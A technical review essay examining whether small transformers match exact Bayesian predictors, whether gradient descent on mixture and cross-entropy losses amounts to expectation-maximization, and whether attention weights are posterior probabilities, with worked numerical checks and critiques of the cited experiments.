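Two different forecasts can have the same entropy. Suppose that only outputs A and B remain unused in the pairing task. The correct forecast gives each a probability of one half, so its entropy is 1 bit. A network that instead gave a probability of one half to each of two outputs that had already appeared would have the same entropy, so its entropy error would be zero even though its log loss would be infinite.

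Agarwal and colleagues argue that the structure of their tasks makes such mismatches unlikely, but they also compare the full distributions using KL divergence and total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one forecast into the other. For new inputs in the pairing task, the KL divergence is 0.00082 nats and the total variation distance is 0.027. For the hidden Markov task, they are 0.00011 nats and 0.018.

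These numbers can't all be right. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, with the divergence in nats, and the same limit applies to averages. With the reported divergences, the distances could be at most 0.020 and 0.007. Some researchers define total variation without the usual factor of one half, which doubles both limits. The figure for the pairing task would then be within its limit, but the one for the hidden Markov task would still be too large.

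The direction of the divergence is also a problem. The paper defines it from the model to the Bayesian forecast. Because a softmax gives every output some probability, this divergence is infinite whenever the evidence rules out an output. Presumably the researchers calculated the reverse divergence, which measures excess log loss, or adjusted the zeros in some way.

The main result still holds. The transformers match the Bayesian predictor well, though less closely than the entropy error of 0.000075 bits suggests. If the total variation distances are correct, the transformers misplace about 2 or 3% of the probability, and the divergences must be at least 0.0015 and 0.0006 nats. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the divergence in the pairing task is below 0.01 nats at every position.

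### Sources with shared structure

Feder and Urbanke provide a stronger test. They compare the network's log loss with the Bayesian predictor's. On the training distribution, the gap measures the KL divergence between the two forecasts, so a network that matched only the entropy of the Bayesian forecast would fail. They also work out how the Bayesian predictor behaves in conditions absent from training, then check whether the network behaves the same way.

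Most of their sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each token has its own row of next-token probabilities. If the rows are independent, observing what follows one token gives no information about what follows another. Feder and Urbanke link the rows in several ways:

- In the product source, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and each value follows its own chain. A predictor that uses this has to learn two 8 × 8 tables instead of one 64 × 64 table.
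- In the hidden product source, 16 tokens stand for pairs in the same way, but the code that assigns tokens to pairs changes with every sequence.
- In the shared-base source, all 64 rows are reshaped versions of one unknown list of token frequencies, so every token observed gives some information about every row.
- The uniform-base source is a control in which the rows have no such list in common.

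A setting called depth controls how uneven the rows are. At depth 0 the random reshaping has no effect, and at greater depths a few tokens dominate each row. The researchers also trained networks on coin tosses and on a mixture of three of the 64-token sources.

Small networks came close to the Bayesian predictor when the structure was visible. On the product source, a two-layer transformer with 544,000 parameters was within 0.009 bits of the Bayesian predictor after 1,024 tokens. Its largest gap was 0.124 bits, after 32 tokens, while a four-layer transformer's largest gap was under 0.05 bits. The two coin networks mentioned earlier differed in loss by 2.293 bits over 256 tosses of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the exact Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits.

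The Bayesian calculation also indicates how much evidence a network will need to reach a given regret. For the product source, Feder and Urbanke set targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 bits of regret. They saved the Bayesian forecasts for new sequences at four combinations of depths before running the transformer on those sequences. In six of the twelve cases, the network reached the target at the same tested length as the Bayesian predictor. In the other six, it needed the next tested length, which was about 20% more tokens.

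### Hidden structure takes more capacity and training

The hidden product source is much harder. The code can take 259,459,200 essentially different forms, and the exact predictor averages over all of them. The table gives regret after 1,024 tokens for two training runs of each network.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret, run 1 (bits) | Regret, run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
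| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Four layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Bayesian, ignoring the pairs | none | 0.124 | – |
| Bayesian, exact | none | 0.038 | – |

With the shorter training, the two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 tokens as unrelated, so they had apparently made little use of the pairs. Four times as much training barely helped them. Using four layers instead of two did help with the same amount of training, so size matters on its own. The random seed matters too, since the two longer four-layer runs differed only in seed and finished at 0.107 and 0.056 bits.

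The success of the eight-layer networks can't be attributed to depth alone, because they were also wider, with 48 times as many parameters as the two-layer networks, and used a different learning-rate schedule. They were still improving when training stopped. Doubling the training from 12.8 to 25.6 million sequences had cut the first run's gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits.

The final regret also makes the networks look a little better than they were earlier in the sequence. After 256 tokens the eight-layer networks were still 0.022 to 0.025 bits behind the exact predictor, about ten times the gap at the end. Feder and Urbanke suggest that prediction is hardest at this point because the evidence has narrowed down the possible codes without identifying one. Early in the sequence the posterior over codes is nearly flat, and late in it one code dominates. In between, an accurate forecast requires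 averaging over many codes with very different weights.

Because the exact predictor has to infer the code, its total loss over the sequence is 27.5 bits higher than that of a predictor that is given the code. This is close to the $\log_2 259{,}459{,}200 \approx 27.95$ bits needed to identify one of 259,459,200 equally probable codes, so the exact predictor has nearly always identified the right code by the end. The eight-layer networks lose 8.5 to 9.6 bits more than the exact predictor, compared with more than 105 for the two-layer networks with the shorter training.

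The pattern was similar for the shared-base source. After 64 tokens, two-layer networks were up to 0.22 bits worse than the exact predictor, while eight-layer networks with more training were less than 0.007 bits worse.

### Four predictions for new conditions

In the harder tests, the networks' weights stay fixed and the Bayesian predictor keeps the training prior. One of these tests uses the scrambled labels described in the previous section. The network and the Bayesian predictor both still decode each token into a pair of values using the code from training, but scrambling makes the two values dependent. The Bayesian predictor's prior contains only independent chains, so it converges to the best forecast that predicts each value from its own current value alone. Its long-run regret is the loss of this forecast minus the loss of a predictor that is given the true source. At depth 4 these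 losses are 5.345 and 3.108 bits, so the predicted regret is 2.237 bits.

After 1,024 tokens, the measured regret was 2.309 bits for the two-layer transformer and 2.299 bits for the exact predictor. Both are higher than predicted, mainly because the prediction is for an endless sequence. At depth 1 the two agreed even more closely, with 1.040 bits for the transformer and 1.039 bits for the exact predictor.

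Equal regrets don't guarantee equal forecasts here, because excess loss equals KL divergence only on the training distribution. Feder and Urbanke therefore measured the divergence between the forecasts directly. It was below 0.005 bits after 1,024 tokens. The match was worse earlier in the sequence. After 32 tokens at depth 4, the two-layer network was 0.209 bits worse than the exact predictor, and the four-layer networks were 0.062 bits worse.

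In another test, the researchers change the product source after 256 tokens by replacing the transition table for one or both of its two values, without any signal to the predictors. Since the Bayesian predictor handles the values independently, two replacements should add exactly twice as much regret as one. At depth 4, one replacement added 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret at 1,024 tokens. The predicted increase for two was 0.345 bits, and the measured increase was 0.350 bits.

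This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The 0.173 bits was measured on the transformer itself, so the theory predicts only the factor of two. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way will show this doubling, whether or not it is Bayesian. The total regret after both replacements is better evidence. It was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the exact predictor.

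The researchers also looked at forecasts made just after a token appears for the first time, when a predictor has no record of what follows it. In the shared-base source, the rest of the sequence still helps. At depth 1 after 64 tokens, the exact predictor saved 0.799 bits compared with giving all tokens equal probability, and an eight-layer transformer saved 0.793. In the uniform-base source, the rest of the sequence doesn't help, so equal probabilities are the best forecast. A transformer trained on that source did less than 0.0005 bits worse than that forecast.

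A network could pass half of this test by predicting whichever tokens have been common so far. That rule would have added 0.337 bits of loss in the uniform-base source. Even in the shared-base source at depth 8, it was 0.211 bits worse than the exact predictor, while the transformer was only 0.012 bits worse. Few tokens are still new after the first 64, so each comparison rests on only about 40 to 60 sequences, but the differences are large enough to hold despite the small samples.

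The last test examines when copying improves prediction, where copying means expecting a token to be followed by the same token as before. Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of four-layer networks on the same shared-base sequences, except that one network in each pair received the tokens after the first in shuffled order. That network could learn how common each token was but not what tended to follow it. The difference between the two networks' losses on ordered sequences therefore measures how much the order improves prediction. For comparison, they calculated the same difference between the exact predictor and a Bayesian predictor that uses only frequencies.

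At depth 3, after 64 tokens, using token order improved the Bayesian predictor's predictions by 0.262 bits and the transformer's by 0.263. At depth 0, token order carries no information, and looking for patterns in it makes predictions worse. This happened to both, as predicted, but after 32 tokens the transformers lost 0.06 to 0.07 bits, about twice as much as the Bayesian predictor.

### Where the match breaks down

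Transformers don't always follow the Bayesian predictor outside their training distribution. Feder and Urbanke gave the transformer trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 a coin with a bias of 0.4. After 256 tosses, the exact predictor had a regret of 0.151 bits and the transformer had 0.130, so the transformer did slightly better by departing from Bayes' rule. When the bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, the transformer's regret was at one point 0.174 bits lower than the exact predictor's, but by the end it was higher.

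The likely cause is that such sequences almost never appeared in training. A coin with a bias of 0.4 gives about 102 heads in 256 tosses, which is eight standard deviations above the average for a bias of 0.2. Training therefore could not correct the network's forecasts for counts like these. The network trained on evenly spread biases, whose training data included all sorts of counts, stayed within 0.009 bits of its Bayesian counterpart in the same tests.

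This may also explain why scrambling the labels caused so little trouble. Each of the two values, taken alone, still behaves much like a chain drawn from the training prior afterwards, and only the dependence between them is new.

Sequences longer than those in training can cause a more regular departure. Cannella and colleagues trained transformers to estimate the unknown rates behind a set of counts, using priors simple enough for them to calculate the exact Bayesian estimate. At the training length, the network's answers were much closer to that estimate than the estimate was to the best possible one. On longer inputs, they fitted a posterior in which each observation has less weight than it should. If the training length is $n$ and the test length is $n_{\text{test}}$, the posterior that fits best is approximately

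$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(\theta)\, p(x \mid \theta)^{\,n/n_{\text{test}}}$$

This happens because the architecture gives these transformers no information about position. Their output for an observation depends only on its value and on the proportions of the values in the whole input, so repeating the entire input doesn't change the output.

If a network of this kind were trained on pairs of tosses from coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, it would respond to four heads as it does to two, with odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the 0.8 coin. The correct odds after four heads are 4⁴, or 256 to 1. The network would still be combining a prior with evidence, but it would be underconfident. Transformers that do encode position may fail in other ways, so this result doesn't carry over directly to the hidden Markov task.

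### From outputs to mechanism

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that small transformers can learn the posterior predictive as a function from contexts to forecasts. The sources were artificial, and in Feder and Urbanke's experiments they had at most 64 symbols and the largest networks had 26 million parameters. The experiments provide much less evidence about how the networks calculate their forecasts.

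In the pairing task, a network can match the Bayesian predictor perfectly without representing any complete pairing. The exact posterior covers more than 10¹⁸ pairings, but to forecast the output for a new input, the network only needs to divide the probability equally among the outputs that haven't appeared yet.

In the hidden product source, no network of this size could work through all 259 million codes one by one, so the eight-layer networks must reach nearly the same forecasts with less computation. Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention finds the relevant earlier positions and counts what followed them, and the MLPs then turn the counts into a forecast. The MLPs would then encode the prior, since the same counts lead to different forecasts under different priors. Feder and Urbanke present this as a hypothesis and did not examine the networks' internals.

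Outputs can still rule out some mechanisms. The eight-layer networks can't be treating the 16 tokens as unrelated, because that would triple their regret. The shared-base networks can't be relying on token frequencies alone, because that rule does much worse than they do at depth 8. But these tests can't distinguish an explicit posterior over codes from a shortcut that gives the same forecasts. Doing so requires measuring the activations and attention weights, and intervening on them.

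## Does gradient descent on these losses carry out expectation-maximization?

Gradient descent carries out expectation-maximization (EM) only loosely for mixture models, and hardly at all for the cross-entropy loss that trains transformers. When the component that produced a data point is unobserved, gradient descent weights its corrections by the same responsibilities as EM, but it takes different steps and can reach a different solution. In language-model training, the correct token is known, and the gradient is the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes.

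The theorem about the optimum doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns where training ends and not how it gets there.

### The gradient identity

Oursland starts from the log-sum-exp of the negative distances. If $e^{-d_j}$ is the likelihood of component $j$, this is the log-likelihood of the input under the whole mixture, up to a constant:

$$L = \log \sum_k e^{-d_k}$$

Only one term of the sum contains $d_j$, so the chain rule gives

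$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j} = \frac{1}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}} \cdot \left(-e^{-d_j}\right) = -r_j$$

The derivative with respect to each distance is minus that component's responsibility.

For three components at distances 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials of the negative distances are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. They add up to 1.503, so the responsibilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Raising the first distance from 0 to 0.01 lowers $L$ by about 0.0066, which is roughly 0.01 times 0.665.

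Fitting a mixture means maximizing $L$, so gradient training reduces every distance, and does so fastest for the component with the largest responsibility. For a Gaussian with unit variance centred on $\mu_j$, the distance is $d_j = (x - \mu_j)^2/2$, and the derivative of $L$ with respect to the centre is $r_j (x - \mu_j)$. Each data point therefore moves every centre towards itself, by an amount proportional to the gap between them times the component's responsibility.

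### An older result

In the first version of the paper, Oursland wrote that nobody, to his knowledge, had stated this connection as a formal identity. His revision credits it to Fisher's identity, which statisticians had used for decades. For observed data $x$, a latent variable $z$ and parameters $\theta$, Fisher's identity is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x \mid \theta) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(x, z \mid \theta)$$

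*Online EM Algorithm for Latent Data Models* (Cappé and Moulines, 2007) states the identity in this general form, and *Optimization with EM and Expectation-Conjugate-Gradient* (Salakhutdinov, Roweis and Ghahramani, 2003) derives it in four lines. The gradient of $\log p(x)$ is the gradient of $p(x)$ divided by $p(x)$. The identity follows from writing $p(x)$ as the sum of $p(x,z)$ over $z$, and the gradient of each term as $p(x,z)\,\nabla \log p(x,z)$.

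If $z$ were known, one would follow the gradient of $\log p(x, z)$. When $z$ is unknown, the correct update averages this gradient over the possible values of $z$, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Oursland's formula is the case in which $z$ is the component and $p(x, z{=}j)$ is $e^{-d_j}$. The result holds for any latent-variable model with a differentiable likelihood, so it is very secure, but it isn't specific to neural networks or transformers.

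The link to EM is also old. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed that both steps of EM maximise a single function, which resembles a negative free energy in physics. If $q$ is any distribution over the latent variable, the function is

$$F(q, \theta) = \sum_z q(z) \log p(x, z \mid \theta) - \sum_z q(z) \log q(z)$$

$F$ equals the log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. The E-step makes that divergence zero by setting $q$ equal to the posterior, and the M-step then maximises $F$ over $\theta$.

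The M-step doesn't have to maximize $F$. After an exact E-step, any change to $\theta$ that raises $F$ raises the log-likelihood by at least as much. Dempster, Laird and Rubin called algorithms that only increase $F$ in the M-step generalized EM. A small enough gradient step on the log-likelihood qualifies, because by Fisher's identity $F$ and the log-likelihood have the same gradient at the current $\theta$.

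Oursland's claim holds best for a mixture with unobserved components. His original version described gradient descent on these losses as "exactly EM", which was too strong. The revision calls it a generalized EM, which is correct for such a mixture if the steps are small enough.

### The same weights but different steps

Jordan and Xu (1995), in *On Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures*, worked out exactly how the two methods differ for mixtures of bell curves. An EM step equals the gradient of the log-likelihood multiplied by a positive-definite matrix. This guarantees that the EM step makes an angle of less than 90° with the gradient. For the centre of a unit-width bell curve, multiplying by the matrix just means dividing by the component's total responsibility:

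$$\text{gradient} = \sum_i r_{ij}(x_i - \mu_j), \qquad \text{EM step} = \frac{\sum_i r_{ij}(x_i - \mu_j)}{\sum_i r_{ij}}$$

Suppose the bell curves are again centred on 0 and 4, with equal and fixed frequencies, and the data are two points at 1 and 2.

| | Centre at 0 | Centre at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total responsibility | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Gradient | +1.98 | −1.05 |
| EM step | +1.34 | −2.03 |

Both methods move each centre in the same direction, but gradient descent moves the first centre further than the second, while EM does the reverse. With the two centres as coordinates of a single point, the directions of the two steps are 29° apart. This happens because EM fully refits each component to its share of the data, however small, whereas gradient descent barely moves a component with a small share.

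The methods also have different guarantees. Jordan and Xu note that EM never lowers the likelihood and needs no step size. If each of the two data points appeared a hundred times, EM would take the same step as before, but the summed gradient would be a hundred times larger. A step size of 0.1, which had moved the first centre from 0 to about 0.2, would now move it to 19.8, far beyond all the data.

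EM and gradient descent can reach different solutions because they take different steps. In *Comparing EM with GD in Mixture Models of Two Components*, Zhang, Poupart and Trimponias (2019) fitted mixtures of two to six components to binary data with two to six features, running each method from 60 random starting points for each of the 25 combinations. EM always used every component. Gradient descent left at least one unused in 10% to 68% of runs, depending on the combination, and in up to 80% when fitting samples of 2,000 points instead of the exact distribution. These solutions can be considerably worse. With two components and ten features, their likelihood per data point averaged 72% of the best possible.

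This happens because EM and gradient descent update a very small mixing weight differently. A component's mixing weight is the fraction of the data that the model attributes to it. Let $Z$ be the ratio of the low-weight component's likelihood to the dominant component's, averaged over the data. At each step, EM multiplies the small weight by $Z$, while gradient descent adds an amount proportional to $Z - 1$.

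If $Z$ is below 1, gradient descent drives the weight to zero in a finite number of steps. Meanwhile, the component's other parameters hardly change, because their gradients are proportional to its weight. EM also shrinks the weight, but never to zero, and it keeps refitting the component without slowing as the weight shrinks. This can raise $Z$ above 1, after which the weight grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in mixtures of two components, some regions trap gradient descent but not EM. They adjusted the mixing weights directly, whereas neural networks usually set such weights through a softmax, so the details would differ in a network.

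Salakhutdinov and colleagues show that EM is fast when the data leave little doubt about which component produced each point, because it then behaves like Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the likelihood to choose its steps. When the components overlap heavily, EM becomes very slow. They put the posterior-weighted gradient into a standard conjugate-gradient optimiser, which outperformed EM on overlapping data and often found a better solution. In one example, the two methods trained a hidden Markov model on human DNA sequences from the same starting point and converged to different solutions.

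Their gradient is the one Oursland calls implicit EM, but they presented it as an alternative to EM. Cappé and Moulines also distinguish gradient methods from EM. They write that, among methods that update a model after every observation, much as neural network training does, the gradient-based ones "bear very little resemblance with the original EM algorithm". Their own method keeps running averages of the responsibility-weighted statistics and uses them to perform a complete M-step after each observation.

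So the disagreement is partly about terminology. Posterior-weighted gradients do connect gradient descent to EM, but results about EM's speed, stability or choice of solution don't carry over to gradient descent.

### Oursland's three conditions

Oursland gives three conditions for implicit EM: the loss must exponentiate the distances, it must normalise the results across components, and training must follow the gradient.

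Normalisation makes the components compete. Suppose the three distances were 10, 11 and 12 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The responsibilities would still be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, because they depend only on the differences between distances. The derivatives with respect to the distances would be just as large in total, even though the input matched none of the components well. If the objective were the plain sum $\sum_j e^{-d_j}$, without the logarithm, the derivative for the nearest component would be only about −0.00005, and the input would have almost no effect on training. Oursland describes a similar loss, maximum correntropy, which is robust to outliers for this reason but does not assign inputs to components.

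Classifiers that give each label an independent yes-or-no probability also fall outside the theory. The gradient for one label doesn't depend on the scores of the others, so responsibility isn't divided among the labels.

The exponential is needed to get the responsibility alone. If a component's likelihood is some other function $f(d_j)$, the derivative of the log-likelihood is the responsibility times the slope of $\log f$. For a bell curve as a function of ordinary distance, $f(d) = e^{-d^2/2}$, the derivative is $-r_j d_j$. The identity is therefore exact when $d_j$ is a negative log-likelihood, which Oursland also calls an energy, but not for every distance.

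The third condition excludes methods such as random search and evolutionary algorithms, which may lower the same loss without using its derivatives.

### Reading a linear layer as distances

Oursland argues in earlier work that the linear layers of neural networks can be interpreted as computing distances, even though networks don't usually do so explicitly. A linear unit outputs $wx + b$. If the data along some direction have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, then the unit with $w = 0.5$ and $b = -2$ measures how many standard deviations an input lies from the mean. An input of 7 gives 1.5. The sign of the output shows which side of the mean the input is on, and taking the absolute value removes it. A network can compute an absolute value with two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

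This reading is valid, but it doesn't quite produce the Gaussian mixture of the EM comparison. The likelihood $e^{-|wx+b|}$ has a sharp peak at the mean, and a Gaussian would need half the squared distance in the exponent instead of the distance itself.

For a transformer's output layer, there is a neater version. The logit of token $j$ is $w_j^\top h + b_j$, where $h$ is the final activation vector. Expanding the square gives

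$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - w_j \rVert^2 = w_j^\top h - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_j \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. The output probabilities are therefore exactly the responsibilities of equal-width bell curves centred on the vectors $w_j$, with prior probabilities that depend on $b_j$ and the length of $w_j$. But this is true even of a layer with random weights, since any softmax output has the form of a posterior. The description is informative only if the activations cluster around those centres.

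### The missing volume term

A probability density has to integrate to one, so a wide bell curve must be lower than a narrow one. For a one-dimensional bell curve with $z = wx + b$ and $w > 0$, the log-likelihood is

$$-\frac{z^2}{2} + \log w - \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The term $\log w$ accounts for the curve's width, because $w$ is one divided by the standard deviation. With many dimensions and a square weight matrix $W$, this term becomes $\log |\det W|$, the volume term.

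Without the volume term, setting $w$ and $b$ to zero would put every input at distance zero, the best possible match, so the component would appear to explain every input equally well. The volume term prevents this because $\log w$ falls to minus infinity as $w$ approaches zero.

Oursland's revision identifies the exact volume term for a linear layer, but wrongly credits it with stopping a component from shrinking to a single point. The term favours such shrinking and instead prevents components from growing infinitely wide. In an ordinary Gaussian mixture, a component centred exactly on one data point can raise the likelihood without limit by becoming ever narrower, so practitioners need another constraint to prevent this.

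Oursland also warns of a feedback loop in which a component with a slightly larger share receives larger gradients, takes an even larger share and eventually dominates. This can happen in mixture fitting, and a similar loop left some components unused in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But they found it with gradient descent and not with EM, so it is poor evidence that a network is performing EM.

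### Cross-entropy pushes where a mixture pulls

Transformers are not trained to fit a mixture to their inputs. With $d_j = -z_j$, so that a high logit counts as a short distance, the cross-entropy loss for a correct token $y$ is

$$\ell = d_y + \log \sum_k e^{-d_k}$$

Mixture fitting raises the log-sum-exp, whereas cross-entropy training lowers it because it appears in the loss with a plus sign. The derivative of the loss with respect to $d_j$ is $1 - r_j$ for the correct token and $-r_j$ for each of the others. The first version of Oursland's paper reverses these signs, which gives the derivatives with respect to the logits instead, but the accompanying explanation describes the effect correctly.

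In the table, the distances are again 0, 1 and 2, and the third token is correct. The last two columns show how much each distance changes in a gradient step of size one, as if training could change the distances directly.

| Component | Distance | Responsibility | Change, mixture fitting | Change, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.665 | −0.665 | +0.665 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | −0.245 | +0.245 |
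| Third (correct) | 2 | 0.090 | −0.090 | −0.910 |

Mixture fitting pulls all three components closer, mainly the first. Cross-entropy pushes the first two away and pulls the third one closer.

EM is designed for unobserved assignments, but here the assignment is observed because the training text contains the next token. If we ran EM anyway, the E-step would give the third component a responsibility of one and the others zero, and the M-step would refit only the third component. So the cross-entropy step does not resemble EM, whether the component is hidden or known.

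It is the difference between two gradients. Since $p(y \mid x) = p(x, y)/p(x)$, the loss can be written as

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(x, y) + \log p(x)$$

Lowering the first term pulls the correct component towards the input $x$. Lowering the second makes $x$ less probable under the mixture as a whole, which pushes every component, including the correct one, away from $x$ in proportion to its responsibility. Mixture fitting aims to increase $p(x)$, so the two objectives are directly opposed on this term.

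This also reverses the feedback. Under cross-entropy, the wrong token with the highest probability gets the strongest push away, so excess probability tends to correct itself.

Cross-entropy doesn't have the same collapse problem either. If all three tokens had the same distance for every input, the loss would be $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ nats, while a network that identified the correct token would have a loss near zero. Oursland writes that nothing in the usual objectives, including cross-entropy, prevents a network from mapping all its inputs to nearby points. For cross-entropy this is wrong whenever the context helps to predict the next token, because making the same prediction for every context gives a higher loss than using the context.

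### Is the label a clamp?

Oursland responds to the point about observed labels by arguing that cross-entropy is a constrained form of the same process. The label clamps the responsibilities, setting the correct component's to one. The gradient then corrects the difference between the current responsibilities and the clamped ones, and the wrong components still share the correction in proportion to their probabilities.

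This describes the gradient accurately. In the example, the clamped responsibilities are (0, 0, 1), the current ones are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), and the difference between them gives the last column of the table with its signs reversed. But EM with clamped responsibilities would weight its updates by (0, 0, 1), not by the difference. The gradient more closely resembles the learning rule of the Boltzmann machine, a neural network from the 1980s. That rule subtracts statistics gathered while the network runs freely from statistics gathered with the data clamped.

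The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the actual value, which is one for the correct token and zero for every other token. Logistic regression has the same gradient, and deriving it doesn't require EM. At the output layer, the EM interpretation gives the wrong tokens' probabilities another name, but it doesn't identify a hidden assignment or guarantee that the loss never rises, either of which would make it more informative.

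EM is more informative for some networks trained on cross-entropy, such as mixtures of experts. In a mixture of experts, several subnetworks each make a forecast, and a gate sets the weight of each forecast. The label identifies the token but not the expert, so a latent variable remains. Suppose the gate gives two experts equal weight, and they assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the correct token. Once the token is known, the experts' responsibilities are also 0.8 and 0.2, and Fisher's identity weights their corrections by these numbers.

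The gate's weights are strictly prior probabilities, 0.5 each in this example, though Oursland calls them responsibilities. They become responsibilities only after they are updated on the correct token. The same distinction matters for attention, because the network also computes attention weights without access to the token it has to predict.

### The MNIST experiments

Oursland (2026) tested the theory for the mixture case in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* by training a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had a single linear layer with 64 ReLU units, whose outputs he treated as distances to 64 components. It was not a transformer, had no attention, and learned without labels, so the results do not bear directly on next-token prediction.

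The first test checked the gradient identity by calculating the responsibilities for 8,192 random values and comparing them with the gradients computed by the software. The largest difference was about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The paper presents this as a confirmed prediction of the theory, but the identity is true by algebra, so a mismatch would only have revealed a bug in the code.

The second test removed parts of the loss. Besides the log-sum-exp term, the full loss contains two terms that substitute for the volume term. A variance term, $-\sum_j \log \mathrm{Var}(d_j)$, penalises units whose output hardly varies between images. A decorrelation term penalises pairs of units whose outputs rise and fall together. Oursland counted a unit as dead if its variance was below 0.01 and measured redundancy as the sum of the squared correlations between different units.

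| Loss | Dead units | Redundancy | Entropy of responsibilities (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp only | 64 of 64 | – | 4.16 |
| Log-sum-exp and variance | 0 | 1,875 | 3.77 |
| All three terms | 0 | 29 | 3.85 |
| Variance and decorrelation only | 0 | 28 | 1.99 |

With log-sum-exp alone, every unit died, as Oursland had predicted. The loss formula is enough to explain this, because ReLU outputs can't be negative and $-\log \sum_j e^{-d_j}$ is therefore lowest when all 64 distances are zero for every image. The entropy of 4.16 confirms this kind of collapse. It equals the logarithm of 64, which means all components had equal responsibility and no single one took over. The result supports the argument about the missing volume term, but any method that minimised this loss would produce the same collapse, whether or not it resembled EM.

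The other rows are even weaker evidence about EM. The variance term becomes infinite as a unit's variance approaches zero, so it directly prevents dead units. The decorrelation term is the same quantity Oursland used to measure redundancy. The network trained on these two terms without log-sum-exp also had no dead units, and its redundancy was practically the same as with all three terms. The added penalties therefore account for both successes. Without decorrelation, a redundancy of 1,875 over 4,032 ordered pairs corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.68, so the units were less alike than Oursland's description of them as nearly identical suggests.

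Log-sum-exp did change one thing, the entropy of the responsibilities, which was 3.85 with it and 1.99 without it. The entropy would be 3.85 if 47 of the 64 components shared each image equally. Separate runs with the same settings suggest that this is close to what happened. On average, 17.2 units had a non-zero output for a given image, which leaves about 47 at distance zero. If distance zero means a perfect match, then nearly three quarters of the components matched a typical image perfectly. This looks little like a mixture model that assigns each image to one or a few components. Oursland interprets the small number of active units as a sign that components have specialised, but he also reads outputs as distances, which would make the active units the ones that don't match the image.

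The third test compared the network with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input from a layer where few units are active at once. Oursland trained a linear classifier to recognise the digits from each network's 64 outputs. The classifier's accuracy was 93.4% with his network and 90.3% with the autoencoder, and his network had half as many parameters. A classifier using the raw pixels reaches about 92%, so his network's gain over raw pixels is modest, although it uses 64 numbers instead of 784. He tuned neither network.

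Oursland also gives no probe accuracy for the network trained on variance and decorrelation alone, which would be the most informative control. Uncorrelated features that all vary between images might well suit a linear classifier even without the log-sum-exp term. Until someone measures that accuracy, the 93.4% can't count as evidence for the EM part of the theory.

Finally, Oursland varied the optimiser and the learning rate. Plain stochastic gradient descent gave probe accuracies between 92.2% and 93.6% over a thousandfold range of learning rates. He suggests that this insensitivity resembles EM, which has no learning rate. But Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, was no more sensitive to the learning rate, with accuracies between 92.9% and 93.5%.

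He was also puzzled that Adam reached a much lower loss, −1,420 compared with −967 at the highest learning rate, without learning better features. The variance term could explain this. Doubling all the weights and biases doubles every distance and quadruples every variance, which lowers that term by $64 \log 4$, or about 89. The correlations stay the same, and the log-sum-exp term barely changes as long as many distances are zero. The loss can therefore keep falling as the weights grow, while the features change only in scale.

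## Are attention weights posterior probabilities?

Attention weights are always the posterior probabilities of some model, but there is little evidence that trained transformers use them that way. In the small networks that researchers have studied most closely, attention mostly collects information from earlier positions, and the MLPs turn it into a belief or a prediction.

The question concerns the forward pass, the computation that turns a sequence into a forecast, so gradients play no part in it.

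### A Gaussian mixture centred on the keys

Suppose that a head's query $q$ came from one of the positions the head can attend to, and nobody observed which. Position $j$ has prior probability $\pi_j$. If it is the source, the query follows a bell curve centred on the key $k_j$, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and for every position. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(j \mid q) \propto \pi_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert q - k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \propto \pi_j \exp\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

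The second step expands the square and drops $\lVert q \rVert^2$, which is the same for every position. With $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d_k}$, the first term in the exponent is the attention score. The second term penalises long keys, and it disappears if the prior favours long keys by the same amount:

$$\pi_j \propto \exp\left(\frac{\lVert k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The posterior $P(j \mid q)$ then equals the attention weight $\alpha_j$ exactly. Chedid proves this for keys of any length, following a construction in *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation* (Gabbur, Bilkhu and Movellan, 2021). If all the keys have the same length, the prior is uniform.

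The prior can matter a great deal. Take one-dimensional keys at 1 and 3, a variance of 1, and a query at 1:

| | Key at 1 | Key at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Likelihood, relative to the nearer key | 1 | 0.135 |
| Posterior, equal to the attention weight | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The query equals the first key, but the head gives 88% of its attention to the second. With equal priors, the same mixture would give 88% to the first. In a head with $d_k = 64$, a key of length 10 has prior odds of about 9.5 to 1 over a key of length 8.

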